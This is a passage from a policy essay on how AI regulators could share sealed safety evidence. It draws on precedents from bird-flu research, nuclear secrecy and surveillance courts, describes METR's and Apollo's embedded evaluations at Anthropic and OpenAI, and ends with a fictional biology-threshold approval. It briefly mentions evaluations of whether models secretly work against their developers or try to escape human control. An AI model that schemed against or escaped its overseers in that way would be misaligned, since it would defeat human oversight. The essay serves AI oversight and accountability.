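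This works tolerably for someone worried about one plant, but badly for anyone looking for favouritism, who would need to compare many. At ten a month, one person would take 100 years to read all 12,000 scenarios, and the law also bars officials from publishing rankings based on them.

An AI regulator would handle far fewer approvals, so a monthly limit would do less damage. A reading room could hold the sensitive parts of a test design, but it would be a poor place for tasks and transcripts, because a visitor who can take notes could copy the few lines that matter.

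### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists with a good reason, such as those tracking flu in poultry, would get the details privately.

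Nobody had a system for sharing the details with only selected scientists. Officials would have had to decide which scientists around the world qualified and how to stop them from passing the details on. They also had to consider export rules and public records law. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because limited sharing looked impractical. In March the board read revised papers, heard new information and reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

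Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter that officials had designed the March meeting to produce that outcome. The other members may simply have found the new information persuasive, but the complaint was hard to dismiss because the National Institutes of Health had funded the research and also ran the board. An AI regulator could avoid both problems by naming the readers of a sealed annex before any test begins and having someone with no stake in the approval run the review.

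### The uranium spill nobody could ask about

In 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began withholding most documents about a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the US Navy, in order to protect sensitive nuclear information. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there, and it could have collected in a way that set off a nuclear chain reaction. Nobody was hurt. The public learned of the leak more than a year later, from a report the commission had to send to Congress.

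The commission had meanwhile issued an order to the company about its safety problems and kept that secret too, so outsiders could not use their right to request a hearing on it. After members of Congress protested, the NRC published the order and began to release other documents. The secrecy rule was meant to keep information from thieves, but officials applied it to whole documents and so hid an accident from the plant's neighbours.

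The NRC has found a better balance for security inspections at ordinary reactors. Since 2006 it has generally published whether inspectors found a problem and whether it was serious, but not what it was. The AI equivalent is publishing whether a model crossed a threshold. Outsiders can notice a plant with repeated serious findings, but they can't tell whether inspectors were too lenient, so someone else has to read the withheld details.

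### Who can read a sealed annex

Legislative committees can question officials in public about what they have read in private. But they have little time and few biologists, and members of the governing party may not want to embarrass the regulator. Their access is uncertain when a company holds the evidence, as a British committee found in late 2026.

The committee wanted METR's full report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after the company had redacted much of the evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would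 keep it confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. Commons committees can formally demand papers but have few practical ways to make a private company hand them over. A licensing statute could avoid this dispute by making a committee's access a condition of every approval.

Inspectors general work inside US agencies but also report to Congress, and they have a legal right to their agency's records. They can spend months on a file, as the health department's inspector general did with the records of 24 drug approvals. But the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate those who had sued.

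Judges can read documents in private, including records that an agency has withheld under FOIA, but they don't always do so. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The government said it contained military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about any secret equipment.

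Even a judge who reads a secret file usually hears only the government's account of it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in the United States, has worked this way since 1978, but a 2015 law requires it to appoint an outside advocate when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it decides an appointment would not be appropriate. The court chooses the advocate from a standing panel of people who can hold security clearances. The advocate can argue for privacy and civil liberties but advises the court rather than representing the person under surveillance, and cannot appeal independently.

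The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court appointed no advocate when the FBI applied four times in 2016 and 2017 to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications by comparing them with the FBI's own files. An advocate who had seen only the applications might have missed most of them. An advocate for the public in AI approvals would therefore need the original test data as well as the regulator's summary. The advocate should also be able to join any case without an invitation.

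### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who currently see the most of frontier developers' private evidence have access because the companies agreed to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR gave the companies private reports and published a shared one. At the start of the shared report, METR stated that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions.

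Anthropic later went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would read the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

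The first large report under this kind of access followed three weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much less reassuring than the one from the spring. Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It did so on competitive grounds, saying the information could "accelerate other AI developers", and did not claim that the evidence would help an attacker. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes it harder for readers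 to rely on METR's reading alone.

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ between them.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can disclose about that |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up AI research | Any non-public information in the report | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether the findings depended on them |
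| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models might secretly work against their developers | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions limit its conclusions, and what it could not assess |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

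Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it pays for computing but not for their work. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

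METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and a period for responsible disclosure before publication.

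NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported critics' view that the assessors' access fell well short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

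The employee rule would matter a great deal in a capture investigation, because an engineer who knew that the company had asked officials to drop a test could tell Apollo only with OpenAI's knowledge. But a regulator should copy the right to describe what a company withheld. Without METR's statement, readers would not have known how much of the evidence was missing.

### Could the checkers be captured?

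Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the task, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

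The most serious problem seems to be that even an evaluator that refuses payment needs access, because its influence and reputation depend on it. METR disputed Anthropic's account of the early warning threshold and revealed the extent of the redactions, which is some evidence of independence. Whether it would do the same if a report threatened a profitable release is still untested.

Evaluators may also be less independent when the company they evaluate pays them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that view. Industrial plants there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal.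 The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, researchers assigned them to plants at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

Random assignment would suit AI reviews too, though few organisations have the necessary skill. Suppose ten are qualified and a developer has befriended two of them. The developer could pick those two if it chose its own reviewers, but the chance of drawing both at random is only 1 in 45.

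A captured agency could pick friendly reviewers too, so an inspector general or a legislative committee should run the draw. Reviewers should also disclose their ties and accept a cooling-off period before working for a developer, since the prospect of a job can influence reviewers as well as regulators.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes a different objection, which would apply even if reviewers were perfectly independent. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so others need to see the evidence to assess an evaluator's judgement. Her argument is weaker for a biology test that compares two groups of novices, because scientists know how to run and criticise such experiments, but it is still a reason not to seal more than necessary.

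Letting more people read a sealed annex makes capture harder but leaks more likely. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. In May they tried to reach internal data through a page METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. To reduce the risk of leaks, reviewers should read the annex at the regulator's premises, on machines with no outside connection, instead of receiving copies.

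### A biology test that crosses the threshold

In this fictional case, Corvane applies for approval of Larch 4, the successor to Larch 3. The Authority publishes the following on 1 October.

| Part | Public text |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A model has a hazardous capability if, with its safeguards off, it raises novices' average score on planning dangerous biological tasks by at least 10 points out of 100. Larch 4 crossed this threshold. |
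| Score | Novices with Larch 4 scored 47, and novices with only the internet scored 31. The gain was 16 points (95% confidence interval: 11 to 21). With safeguards on, the gain was 2 points (−3 to 7). |
| Design | Two outside laboratories divided 450 novices at random into three equal groups. Each person had two days and an hour's training. Biologists marked the plans without knowing who had used the model. |
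| Decision | Corvane may offer Larch 4 over the internet with its safeguards on. It may not release the model weights. |
| Reason | Customers cannot reach the version that gave substantial help. The Authority will suspend access if the gain with safeguards on reaches 5 points in any later test. |
| Staff dissent | One of seven reviewers recommended refusal, because the results with safeguards on do not rule out a gain above 5 points. |
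| Withheld | The tasks, marking guide and transcripts, and the details of one safeguard failure. Publication could help someone cause mass casualties. |

The index lists everything in the sealed annex under neutral titles. An inspector general has chosen the two outside biologists at random. A legislative committee may read the whole annex, and so may a judge if anyone sues.

| Sealed item | Regular readers | Release date |
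|---|---|---|
| A: Tasks and marking guide, 85 pages | The Authority's reviewers, two outside biologists, the public advocate's expert and the inspector general | None set. The inspector general reviews the need for secrecy every two years. |
| B: Transcripts from 300 novices | The same | The same |
| C: Report on a safeguard failure, 2 pages | The same, and Corvane's security staff | 30 December, if the laboratories confirm that the repair works |
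| D: Emails between Corvane and the Authority about the test, 30 pages | The same as A | 1 October, with hazardous phrases removed |

The dates differ because the dangers last for different lengths of time. A description of a safeguard failure loses most of its value to an attacker once Corvane has fixed the safeguard, so 90 days should be enough. Instructions for a biological task could still be dangerous in 20 years. If the fix takes longer than expected, the inspector general can extend the December date but must announce the extension and give a reason.

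Suppose the advocate's expert reads the marking guide and finds that the novices attempted 48 tasks, but the published scores count only 40 because the Authority left out the other eight at Corvane's request. If the Authority had counted all 48, the gain with safeguards on would have been 6 points instead of 2, which is above the level for suspension. The expert can publish those figures without describing any of the tasks. Corvane might have had a good reason for its request, such as a fault in the eight tasks, but the Authority would then have to give that reason in public.
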